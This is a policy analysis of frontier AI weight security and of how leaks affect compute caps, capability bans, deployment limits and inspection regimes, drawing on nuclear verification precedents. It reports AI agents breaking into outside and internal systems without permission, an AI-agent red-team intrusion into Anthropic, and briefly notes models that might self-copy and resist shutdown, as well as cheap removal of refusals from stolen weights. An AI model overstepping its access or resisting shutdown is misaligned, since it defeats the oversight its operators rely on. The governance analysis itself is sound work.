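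Anthropic sounded less sure of itself when it wrote for investors. Its filing for a stock market listing in October warned that states or insiders might gain access to proprietary data, including information about its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing mentions people who might get jobs under false identities and employees whom outsiders might pressure. The warning shows that Anthropic won't promise investors it can keep states and insiders out. It isn't an admission that the defences are poor, since companies routinely list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly because investors may sue over an omission.

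### Insiders

American prosecutors have brought at least two criminal cases against engineers at leading AI companies, and neither involved weights. In 2024 they charged Linwei Ding of Google with stealing more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for companies in China. Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets* notes that the files described the data centres where Google trains and runs large models. Prosecutors said that for about a year Ding pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

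Ding's method would have worked poorly for stealing weights. Five hundred documents fit easily into ordinary office traffic, but a weight file of several terabytes doesn't, and a cap on outgoing data could block the weights without blocking the documents. His case is better evidence that a trusted employee can steal for a long time without setting off an alarm.

The second case is still only an accusation. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) describes a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI said that he planted it a few days before a search team found it on 30 September, and that the company had seen no sign that he took weights, source code or customer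 data.

OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the device so quickly. Anthropic had announced similar sweeps of its own offices two years earlier, so the danger was already known. But the complaint says that cameras recorded Alfozan nearly a dozen times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to use, and that the room had no camera when the device was installed. If the accusation is true, a person willing to spy on the company had worked there for more than a year.

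### What AI adds to an attack

AI changes what an attacker can do with a given budget. AISI measures this on the same simulated company network it used to compare open-weight and closed models. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that test, completed 16 steps on average. AISI puts the cost of a long run with a leading Claude model at about $85, so the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest attacker would pay for eleven runs, even if the attacker lacked the skill to carry out any of the steps by hand.

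The simulation makes attacking easier than it would be at a good laboratory. It has no active defenders, so a model doesn't need to avoid detection. An attacker who took over a real laboratory's network would also still have to get terabytes of weights past a limit on outgoing data. On the other hand, a simulated company has no staff to bribe and no careless suppliers, and real attackers rely heavily on both.

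In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up, tried to break into Anthropic under a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its human researchers failed for several days, but its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, but not source code or weights.

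Both companies had something to gain from their versions of the story. Cathedral sells security services and has contracts with three federal agencies, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic says it detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and hiding part of what it did. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's story.

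The result is mildly reassuring about weight security, because the agents got deep into the business systems without reaching the weights. But Cathedral had to obey the programme's rules, and a thief could have kept going. Information about salaries and job offers would also help an intelligence service decide which engineer to approach.

Further evidence came in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their own agents had entered outside organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets (usually passwords and access keys), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

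Anthropic's incidents are the most relevant to security, because the company believed the tests had no internet connection. The earliest break-in happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. A developer can therefore be wrong for three months about whether part of its network is isolated, and RAND asks for an isolated network at SL5.

These incidents do not show that the weights were equally exposed. The faulty connection in the Anthropic and Meta cases was in test environments that a contractor, Irregular, had set up, and a company may guard its weights far more carefully than a test. None of the three laboratories reported losing weights. The agents also attacked whatever they could find, often by guessing passwords, and an ordinary company's web application is much easier to break into than a frontier developer's weight store.

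### Which attackers a leading laboratory can keep out

The judgements below apply to the best-protected laboratories and to attackers who specifically want the weights. A copy on a less careful partner's servers would be more likely to leak in every row.

| Attacker | Can the laboratory protect its weights? | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs (OC1) | Very probably | Basic controls stop most of them, even with some help from AI | High |
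| Skilled individuals and small teams (OC2) | Probably, though they may reach business systems | Cathedral's agents got in but did not reach weights | Moderate |
| Criminal groups from outside (OC3) | More likely than not | Anthropic claims to stop them, and no such theft is public | Low |
| Insiders with access to weights (OC3) | Not reliably | Anthropic excluded them in 2025, and Ding stole other files for a year | Moderate |
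| Leading cyber powers, standard operations (OC4) | Probably not for long | No developer has shown outsiders that it can | Moderate |
| The most capable states, top priority (OC5) | No | RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could, and nothing public suggests otherwise | High |

The entry for criminal groups could change soonest. They have the most to gain from AI that does a skilled hacker's work for $85, and they can also bribe an insider, which would move them down a row in the table. For the two classes of state attacker, the main uncertainty is whether a state has already taken the weights or is only able to.

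Nearly all of this evidence comes from American companies. Chinese developers have disclosed much less about how they guard the models they don't publish, so the US government would be guessing about the laboratories whose security it most wants an agreement to improve.

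## Whether leaks make compute and capability limits unenforceable

Governments that agree to limit AI itself may treat weight security as a side issue. But a compute limit works because inspectors can concentrate on large groups of chips, and a thief with a finished model may not need a large group. The argument that leaks would make such limits unenforceable runs as follows:

1. The weights of a powerful model leak.
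2. The thief runs or modifies the model on too few chips for inspectors to notice.
3. Governments adopted the limit to prevent exactly this use.
4. The limit therefore fails.

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, comes closest to making the whole argument in *The Closing Window* (2026). He is concerned with "catastrophically dangerous" models, which could cause a catastrophe, help build a model that could, or do either after modification. Because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, he concludes that such a model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster.

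Leaks are likely enough to take seriously, because even the best laboratories probably can't keep out a determined state. Whether leaks make compute and capability limits unenforceable depends on how many chips a thief needs to use the stolen weights and on what the limits are meant to achieve.

### Running a stolen model on 16 chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Suppose a criminal gang steals a model with a trillion weights. Stored at 8 bits each, the weights take up one terabyte, about the size Barnett gives for the top open-weight models. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so the model would fit on an unmonitored cluster, with 280 gigabytes left for the text it is processing.

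The cluster's speed depends mainly on how fast its chips can read the weights from memory, which they must do each time the model writes another token. If each chip reads three terabytes a second, delays waste half of that, and each conversation needs five gigabytes of working memory, the cluster could read the whole file 24 times a second and hold about 50 conversations at once. Each reading adds one token to every conversation, so the cluster would produce 1,200 tokens a second, or about 100 million tokens (roughly 75 million words) a day.

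The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Many large models would run faster because they use only some of their weights for each token, while very long documents would slow the cluster down.

An output of 100 million tokens a day is enough for some crimes but not others. The cluster could write a 100,000-word manual for making a pathogen in about an hour and a half, while carrying on 49 other conversations. AISI's simulated attacks on a company network used 100 million tokens each, so the gang could attempt about one a day. But an organisation would need 200 such clusters, or 3,200 chips, to run 10,000 copies of the model at once. Barnett makes a similar point about models that become more capable when they run for longer. If a dangerous result takes enough computation, only large clusters can produce it, and inspectors may already be monitoring those.

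Developers don't disclose the size of their closed models, so a stolen model might not fit on the gang's chips. A model with five trillion weights would take up five terabytes at 8 bits per weight, four times the memory of 16 H100s. However, the draft measures clusters by speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that 50 older A100 chips count as slightly less than 16 H100s but hold four terabytes. At the prices Rahman uses, they would cost about $350,000. Storing the weights at 4 bits each would lose some quality, but the model would then take up 2.5 terabytes and fit easily.

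Rahman would close this gap by also monitoring any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The gang would then need a monitored cluster to run the larger model, unless it split the model across several small clusters. It could still run the one-terabyte model on an unmonitored cluster.

Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s. Even that limit wouldn't cover the trillion-weight model, which needs only 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, less than the 640 gigabytes that eight H100s hold. The lower limit would also make the inspectors' work much harder. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

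A leak can also make smaller clusters relevant to enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. If a stolen model lets anyone break a rule with 16 chips, the threshold for that rule drops to 16 chips or fewer, even if the treaty sets a higher number. The paper covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary graphics cards and processors could also be used to commit violations.

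### Modifying a stolen model

The gang may want to change the model as well as run it. The draft caps further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in about 73 days. That figure ignores memory, so it exaggerates what the gang could do. In ordinary training, the chips must store several extra numbers for every weight. Rahman estimates that 16 H100s have room to train a model of about 91 billion weights, less than a tenth the size of the stolen one.

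The gang could get round this by training a small add-on and leaving the stolen weights unchanged. Training takes at most about six operations per weight for each token. Ten million tokens of examples may well be enough to remove the model's refusals, and training on them would take up to 6 × 10^19 operations, or about an hour at the speed the draft assumes.

Making the model substantially more capable would probably take far more examples and changes to far more of the weights. The gang could link several unmonitored clusters over the internet, which Rahman finds feasible but inefficient. It would then need more chips, more buildings and more people, any of whom might reveal the operation.

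### A cap on training compute

A gang that runs a leaked model and trains it for an hour on 16 chips doesn't break the draft agreement's limits on training. The draft lets people run existing models, and that much training is far below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins. The leak doesn't defeat the draft's purpose either, because it only gives more people access to the best existing model, and producing a better one still takes more training or research.

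Stolen weights give someone violating the agreement a head start because the cap counts only the operations in a new training run. Adding 10^23 FLOP of training to a stolen model that was trained with 10^26 FLOP produces a much better model than using 10^23 FLOP to train one from scratch. The draft's lower cap on further training of older models reduces this advantage, but neither cap stops the thief from using the stolen model without further training.

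A compute cap can work despite leaks as long as existing models are fairly safe to run. If they aren't, a cap on training alone still protects people from future models, but it doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen model that has already been trained.

### A ban on holding a capability

A capability limit might ban anyone from having a model that can design a pathogen. One leak of such a model's weights can defeat the ban, because every copy has the full forbidden ability.

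A developer can create a forbidden model by accident, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. This is one reason Scher and colleagues propose limiting computation rather than capabilities. Suppose Norland's company trains a model in January, discovers the forbidden ability in March and responsibly deletes the weights in April. If the gang copied the weights in February, it still has a model that no lawful developer may keep, and it can run the model on a cluster too small for inspectors to notice.

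Every model that might turn out to have the ability would need strong security before training began, because it would be too late to start once the test results came back.

Even if no one had stolen the weights, Norland's rivals would have reason to doubt that they had been deleted. Barnett points out that ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves more along the way. Tamper-proof logs would help, but the company could still extract a copy from its own hardware more easily than any outsider could. Barnett would therefore have inspectors monitor the company's use of its chips from the moment such a model existed. Even this might fail if someone had taken a copy before the monitoring began.

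A leak of model weights doesn't always make compute and capability limits unenforceable. If only one criminal group has the weights, the police might find them before they spread, although they would struggle to establish that nobody had made another copy. If the group posts the weights online and thousands of people download them, governments could do little to enforce the limits on that model.

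Barnett discusses future models that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and resist shutdown without a gang's help. He cites a RAND report that considers stopping such a model by using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and he warns that even these measures might not be enough.

Governments can rely less on security if they set a compute cap well below the level at which they expect the forbidden ability to appear. If the margin is large enough, there is no forbidden model to steal. Barnett thinks this would cost far less than containing a dangerous model after someone had trained it.

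### A limit on deployment

Governments might instead let a company train a model but forbid it to offer the model widely until the model passes certain tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to verify such a rule, including monitoring devices on chips and interviews with staff. It covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller users.

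That is a sensible scope for mass deployment. A service that gave 100 million people 2,000 words each a day would need about 43,000 chips, assuming every 16 chips produce 75 million words a day. A thief could hardly run such a business in secret, even with a perfect copy of the model. The rule would therefore remain mostly effective after a leak if governments adopted it to prevent mass unemployment or propaganda on a national scale, but not if they wanted to stop a terrorist from asking one model a few hundred questions.

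To catch the terrorist, monitors would have to watch every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights, during training and deployment, in the data centre where the developer trained the model and perhaps a few others. They write that strong weight security "may be the only chance to monitor inference", or running a finished model. Inspectors there could look for forbidden work or, as Barnett mentions, check that the chips ran only approved models.

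MIRI restated the idea in March 2026, calling it difficult but perhaps doable if developers can secure the weights in a small number of data centres. Scher and Thiergart say this security must hold against insiders and be verifiable by another party. A deployment rule that covers every copy therefore depends on how well the weights are secured.

Commercial practice makes weights harder to secure. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how companies serve customers from rented chips, shared data centres and widely separated regions, and keep the same weights in place for millions of requests.

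Companies probably don't spread a service across many sites mainly because any one site lacks chips, since the service in the example needs 43,000 chips and the largest data centres have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. But serving everyone from two or three buildings would give a company less protection against power cuts and make distant customers wait slightly longer for answers. Some governments would also object to depending on a model kept abroad. A treaty could reasonably impose these drawbacks only on the few models that are most dangerous in small-scale use.

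### A pause that depends on a lead

A country that is ahead can pause on its own if it expects to restart before anyone catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together and nobody else did, they would probably have a couple of years before anyone else caught up.

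Scher and Thiergart say that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls on chips and very strong security for weights. It could then control frontier development through domestic law. This plan depends most obviously on weight security, because a rival that stole the best American model would erase the American lead in existing models.

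The United States would still have more chips and any research methods the thief had missed, so it might build the next model sooner once it resumed development. During the pause, though, Chinese developers could work on improving the stolen model while American developers waited. The American government might not know about the theft, and so might continue the pause even after losing its lead.

A criminal gang that stole model weights and kept them to itself would not reduce the lead in AI. Protecting that lead requires security that can stop rival states, the attackers laboratories are furthest from being able to stop.

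### Faster algorithms and models that do research

Compute limits weaken even if nothing leaks, because algorithms keep improving. The MIRI draft assumes a threefold gain each year, which is the lowest estimate Barnett cites. The highest is sixtyfold. Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The table shows how long it would be, without better chips, before someone could train an equally capable model with 10^22 FLOP, which takes 16 H100s about a week.

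| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Basis | Time until a week on 16 H100s is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Rahman's assumption for a world with the MIRI agreement | About 23 years |
| 3 times | Lowest estimate that Barnett cites | About 8 years |
| 60 times | Highest estimate that Barnett cites | Just over 2 years |

After that time, a gang can train its own copy instead of stealing one. Weight security can delay the spread of a particular ability, but only restrictions on research can delay it for decades.

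Governments could keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that rules based only on training compute will need continual adjustment, and eventually tests of models' capabilities or outputs. The paper also cites a warning that thresholds low enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many ordinary academic and business uses.

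A leak could speed up algorithmic progress if the stolen model can do AI research. The draft restricts such research and verifies the restrictions partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But interviewing all of them would not reveal copies of a stolen model doing the research in a rented warehouse.

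Barnett expects that models able to automate research could drive rapid progress just by being run. Progress might be slow on 16 chips, because researchers have to test their ideas and chips can't run the model and experiments at the same time. A state with several thousand hidden chips would have much less trouble. It could use the stolen model to find ways to train models with forbidden abilities on small clusters, and the cap on training would then fail for everyone. The theft of a model that is very good at AI research may therefore defeat a compute cap that could survive the theft of many other models.

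### How limits reduce what there is to guard

Limits on AI can in turn make weight security easier. A cap on training means fewer new models to protect, and rules that gather chips into declared data centres mean fewer places to keep those models. The MIRI draft lets its technical body order further consolidation if a country's chips are in too many places to monitor.

Suppose that without limits, companies keep 20 frontier models at 30 sites each, or 600 copies. If each copy has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 95%. With limits, there might be five models at six sites each, and the chance of a leak from those 30 copies would be about 14%. Thieves would concentrate on the remaining sites, but even if this tripled each copy's risk, the chance of at least one leak would be about 36%.

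These invented figures make limits look very helpful, but they cover only one year. A halt might last for decades, and 30 copies guarded for 20 years carry the same total risk as 600 copies guarded for one year. A halt also keeps old weights valuable, so security staff would have to guard the smaller number of copies for much longer.

### Which limits need security first

Negotiators don't have to solve weight security before they agree to anything. How much they need depends on the limit they choose.

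| Limit | What one leak does | Need for strong security before the limit starts |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Spreads existing abilities without raising the highest level | Low, unless a covered model is dangerous to run or very good at AI research |
| Ban on holding a capability | Can put the forbidden ability permanently out of reach | High, from before training, against criminals as well as states |
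| Limit on deployment | Lets small-scale use escape, while mass use still needs many chips | Low for mass effects, high for misuse by individuals |
| Pause that depends on a lead | Removes the lead in existing models | High, mainly against rival states |

The exception for a compute cap is the hardest part to judge, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much a thief could do with the strongest closed models on a small cluster. Developers could resolve part of this uncertainty by telling a treaty body, in confidence, how much memory each model needs. If the largest models need ten terabytes even after compression, a memory limit on unmonitored clusters would help more than the trillion-weight example suggests.

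A direct test would be more informative. Evaluators could remove a closed frontier model's refusals, then give it and the best open-weight model 16 H100s each for a month and the same tasks in hacking, biology and AI research. If the closed model achieved little more than the open one, stealing it would do little more to weaken a compute cap. If the closed model found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, governments would need to secure its weights before relying on any cap. Repeating the test on ordinary graphics cards would help answer the question that *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open.

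The chips would cost about half a million dollars, which is very little for a frontier developer. However, the evaluators should work inside the laboratory, because a thief would most want a copy with its refusals already removed.

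## Checking another state's lab security by inspection and audit

Some limits on AI are effective only if laboratories keep their model weights secure, so each party to an agreement needs to be able to check the security of the others' laboratories. The oldest way is to send people to read records, inspect buildings and talk to staff. Governments have decades of experience with this at nuclear sites, where they have let outsiders check their uranium much more closely than their security.

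### Why security is harder to check than chips

An inspector can check whether a data centre holds 10,000 chips by counting them, and a second inspector should get the same answer. To judge a laboratory's security, the inspector has to compare its defences with an attacker's abilities, but can inspect only the defences. A laboratory that could have stopped a criminal gang one week may be unable to stop it the next because somebody has found a flaw in the login software, even though nothing at the laboratory has changed.

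A lab's lack of known thefts is weak evidence that it is secure, since a theft of weights can easily go unnoticed. Inspectors can show that a lab is insecure by finding one vulnerability, but they can't prove it secure, however many working safeguards they find.

The inspector may also work for the state most likely to steal the weights. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors sent only to certify a site's computing power might learn what security systems it has. An inspector checking security would have to learn this.

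The risk of inspections depends on the security level the agreement requires. If the United States and China promised each other SL3, each would assume that the other's intelligence service could probably break in, so an inspector's notes would mainly make the break-in easier. If they promised SL5, the same notes might allow a break-in that would otherwise be impossible.

### What people can find out

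| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | How a laboratory or state can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Rules exist, and records say that staff follow them | Procedures, suppliers, names of people with access | Falsify the records |
| Accredited outside auditors | Controls worked during the audit | A list of weaknesses, which the audit firm then holds | Choose a lenient firm or hide systems from it |
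| Inspectors from both rivals | Guards, barriers and searches match their description | Layout and equipment, directly to the rival | Tidy up before the visit |
| Attack test by a neutral team | Whether a team with stated means got in | A working route into the site, if there is one | Raise defences for the test |
| Staff interviews | How people really work | Which employees are unhappy or short of money | Coach the staff |
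| Whistleblower channel | Faults that managers know about and hide | The fault itself | Frighten staff or tell very few of them |
| National intelligence | Signs of a theft, or a way in | Nothing the other state has agreed to show | Counterintelligence |

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, mainly discuss how to detect forbidden training and hidden data centres, but they would also have inspectors check that data centres have put the required security protocols in place. They warn that operators could falsify the logs. As one remedy, they describe challenge inspections, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can carry out at short notice. A company given little notice might have time to write a security policy but not to train its guards.

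To limit what inspectors learn, negotiators could borrow from the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over one another's territory. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observers may use only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and that the observed country can supply the aircraft. For a laboratory, the equivalent would be a fixed list of questions. An inspector could check whether guards search everyone who leaves the building where the weights are kept, because the answer would be of little use to a thief. A good auditor would also want to know which version of the software controls outgoing data, but the inspector could not ask, because the answer might point to a known flaw.

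An accredited audit firm could question a lab about its security and keep the answers from the rival government, if both governments trusted the firm. An American or Chinese firm would struggle to earn that trust. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and American authorities can demand information from companies under secrecy orders. Firms from third countries would be easier to accept, though a large state could still hack them.

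Using two firms would give a rough estimate of how many faults each one misses. Suppose one firm finds 12 faults at the Norland company's laboratory, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second firm found half of the first firm's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. The firms found 16 between them, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one firm to find is usually hard for the other. The firms could describe every fault they found to the company and give Norland's treaty partners only the estimate.

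A neutral team could also run the annual test attack in the sample clause, which would avoid choosing between Norland's intelligence service and a rival's. But the best attackers mostly work for large states, so a neutral team might be less skilled than the attackers it is meant to imitate. Its failures would also be weak evidence that the sites are secure. A team with a 26% chance of getting into each of ten sites would fail at all ten about one time in twenty, so even ten failed attacks can't confidently rule out a one-in-four chance of getting into each site.

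A successful test attack causes a different problem, because the rival learns that a way in exists. The team could give the laboratory 60 days to repair the fault, then test it again before reporting. The rival would learn that the site had passed, but not that it had failed at first. The team could publish combined yearly totals for both countries, so that outsiders would know how often first test attacks succeed.

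### Employees, informers and spies

Baker and colleagues expect interviews and whistleblowers to work because large groups find it hard to keep a secret. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. But Baker and colleagues are writing about rules on how companies use large numbers of chips, and hiding a forbidden training run takes many accomplices. One person, however, can leave a copy of the weights on a test server without help, and perhaps nobody remembers it is there.

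Interviews are better at finding faults that staff tolerate. If an engineer shares his password because getting approved access takes a day, his colleagues probably know. An inspector who separately asks five of them how they get access to the weights may hear two different answers. Baker and colleagues would restrict such interviews to a narrow, agreed set of questions, and suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of third countries to conduct them. That would also make it harder for an intelligence service to use the interviews to look for engineers to bribe.

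A whistleblower needs a safe way to make contact and a reason to take the risk. Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings, because a state could block other channels. For rewards, Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case about misuse of customers' money. Reporting a badly protected server would not lead to a settlement, so a treaty would need to offer fixed rewards. It would also need to change national secrecy laws, under which an engineer who described the server to a foreign inspector might go to prison.

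A report of a security flaw at a laboratory would be valuable to a thief. Such reports should therefore go to a neutral office that tells the laboratory at once and informs other governments only if the laboratory fails to fix the flaw.

National intelligence agencies can gather evidence about another state's labs without its permission. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. For model weights, agencies are more useful for detecting leaks than for measuring security. They might hear, for example, that a gang is offering a model for sale. To measure a lab's security directly, they would have to attempt the theft that the agreement is supposed to prevent, and if they found a way in, their government would rather keep it secret than report it. Other treaty members would also have no way to check an agency's claims.

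### Nuclear safeguards and nuclear security

Bucknall and colleagues mention nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent for checking weight security without seeing the weights. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because safeguards inspectors are there to check that a government has not diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons, not to judge how well a site is protected against thieves.

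*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares what a state reports with what IAEA inspectors measure and with other information, such as news reports and satellite images. If a plant declares 100 kilograms of enriched uranium and inspectors can find only 92, the operator has to explain the difference. But if all 100 kilograms are there, the material accounts balance even if the plant is poorly secured.

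Protecting nuclear material from theft is a separate task, which governments have kept for themselves. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), quotes IAEA guidelines that say responsibility for a state's physical protection system "rests entirely with the Government of that State". The guidelines recommend measures such as vaults, alarms and trained guards, but they are voluntary and give other states no right to check. Officials told GAO that the right measures often depend on local circumstances and secret intelligence that only the host government has.

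The IAEA reviews a state's security when the state invites it, so a state that expects embarrassing findings can avoid review. Under the agency's International Physical Protection Advisory Service, a team of foreign experts compares the state's arrangements with the guidelines and recommends improvements. By December 2010 the service had completed 49 missions in about 30 countries.

### American visits to foreign nuclear sites

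The United States sent an estimated 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium abroad, and nearly all its nuclear cooperation agreements require partners to protect American material. But the Government Accountability Office found that none of the 27 agreements in force gave the United States a specific right to verify that protection. Most only allowed the parties to review it together and consult about it.

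American teams visit nuclear sites abroad when the partner country agrees. They made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. Sites met the IAEA guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. On the other seven, either the team couldn't assess the site or the records were missing. These results show that a government's written guarantee was poor evidence of how well sites were actually protected. They don't show what share of the world's nuclear sites were badly protected, because the agencies gave priority to countries holding the most dangerous material.

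Some visits led to improvements. One country installed perimeter fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers after a team recommended them. Other visits achieved less. Staff at one site described theirs as a "tour" that produced no written advice. In the early 2000s, the supervisor of a research reactor rejected a team's criticism on the grounds that security was a matter of national sovereignty and the guidelines were open to interpretation.

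The American teams were also slow to return to sites that fell short. In 13 of 21 such cases, five years or more passed before another visit. The agencies aimed to visit every country holding large amounts of weapons-usable American material at least once every five years, but they met this goal for two countries and missed it for 21. The State Department said that partners had admitted the teams to every site they asked to see, so foreign refusals can't explain all of these delays.

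GAO recommended asking for access rights in new agreements. The Energy Department and the nuclear regulator objected that partners might demand the same access to American sites. In August 2015 the State Department told GAO that it had not acted on the recommendation because it didn't believe partners would agree to grant access rights. The same year, GAO identified 11 important sites, holding more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium, that no team had visited for over 20 years. The Energy Department cited "political challenges, including access to key sites" (ExchangeMonitor, *U.S. Fails To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material*, 2015).

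Most of these partners were friendly, and US agencies sometimes obtained a visit because a country was waiting for a licence to import more uranium. Advanced chips could give the United States similar leverage over foreign data centres. That leverage wouldn't work on a Chinese laboratory that already had enough chips, and it wouldn't give China a similar way to inspect American laboratories.

Cooperation between rivals has also produced results. Another GAO report found that an American programme had made considerable progress in securing Russian warhead and material sites, but that doubts about Russia's political commitment made its future unclear. Russia ended most of the joint work at the end of 2014.

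Energy Department officials told GAO that the best evidence that U.S. security visits to foreign nuclear sites worked was that no American material had been stolen from one since the 1970s. GAO thought this was a poor measure because the inventories were incomplete. In 1993, American agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium abroad. A lack of known thefts is even weaker evidence of security for AI weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

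### IAEA tools that might help with weights

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looked for equivalents that could monitor computing hardware or the development of models. She considered how complex each would be, who would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. The three tools she discussed in detail have some use for checking weight security, though she did not assess them specifically for that purpose.

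She rates a public database of open sources as highly feasible, because nobody needs a government's permission to build one. Twice a day, the IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts, which analysts then confirm or discard. An AI version could collect court cases, reports of break-ins and leaked files. It would reveal careless laboratories and public leaks but miss a quiet theft by an intelligence service.

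Voluntary reporting is a second option. States already send the IAEA more trade data than their agreements require, and AI developers could likewise announce outside audits, report incidents and publish the results of test attacks. Developers can safely disclose that an audit took place, but publishing detailed results of a test attack on the systems that store the weights would be safe only after they had fixed the flaws, and perhaps not even then.

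Krawec's third example, a full inventory of data centre hardware, is the least feasible for now because it needs a central authority that can demand it. Negotiators could adapt the idea into a confidential list of every authorised copy of a model. A laboratory would fail if an inspector found an unlisted copy, such as one on a forgotten test server, but the list wouldn't reveal a theft.

Combining sources is probably the most useful practice to borrow from the IAEA. Suppose Norland declares that all copies of a company's model are in one building, while the company's sales brochure offers customers servers on another continent. Neither document looks suspicious alone, but together they give inspectors reason to ask whether there are copies elsewhere. The IAEA's tamper-evident seals could also help. An unbroken seal on a server cabinet suggests that nobody has opened the cabinet since the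 last visit, though it can't rule out theft over the network.

### A check that rivals could accept

Negotiators can ask for peer review, for proof that a laboratory followed a security process, or for proof that it passed security tests.

Peer review on the IAEA model would be the easiest option to accept, because the host invites the experts and decides what to do with their advice. The United States and China could each invite experts from third countries almost immediately, and their laboratories would probably become more secure. But neither government would learn much about the other's laboratories, so peer review alone couldn't support a limit that depends on strong security.

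Passing a test attack is much better evidence of security, but it requires letting skilled outsiders look for a way to steal the weights. A government would be reluctant to allow this at a working laboratory, especially one that is supposed to meet SL5.

Checking security procedures exposes less about a laboratory. Inspectors would confirm that guards searched people leaving the weight store, that the laboratory kept an up-to-date list of copies and that staff practised responding to a break-in. A laboratory could do all this and still have a serious flaw in its software, but security failures often occur in such routines. In 2009 GAO visited five foreign research reactors where the United States had paid for security upgrades and found conditions below the IAEA guidelines at four of them. At two, the guards had never held an emergency exercise with the outside force meant to help them. At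 one, staff let visitors into restricted areas without searching them.

Two states that distrust each other could probably accept checks on the security process if inspectors from third countries carried them out using a fixed list of questions. One question could cover a test attack by a neutral team. The inspectors would confirm that the test had taken place and that the laboratory had fixed the flaws the team found, without learning what those flaws were. This would give the United States and China more assurance than peer review, with less risk than letting each other's officials into their laboratories.

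It would still be more than the United States obtained from most of its nuclear partners, so the agreement should fix the number of visits and set a deadline for revisiting any site that fell short. It should also say what happens if a government refuses to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. This rule would suit weight security well, because the other parties could prove a refusal without knowing anything about the site's defences.

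## Checking security by technical measurement

Inspectors can visit a laboratory only a few times a year, but devices could take measurements there continuously. They could check that weights stay encrypted outside approved chips, that nobody has opened the machines holding them, and that the data leaving the building matches the company's description. People who design such devices mainly want to catch governments using chips for forbidden training. Some of the same equipment could help protect weights, because a device that checks outgoing traffic for the results of forbidden work can also check it for stolen weights.

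### A fingerprint for a file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string.

A government can use a file's hash to commit itself to the file without showing it to anyone. Suppose a company in Norland hashes the weights of a new model in January, and Norland sends the hash to Estmark. In June the two governments agree to test the model at a secure site, where a computer hashes the file that the company supplies. If the new hash matches January's, the company hasn't substituted a weaker model.

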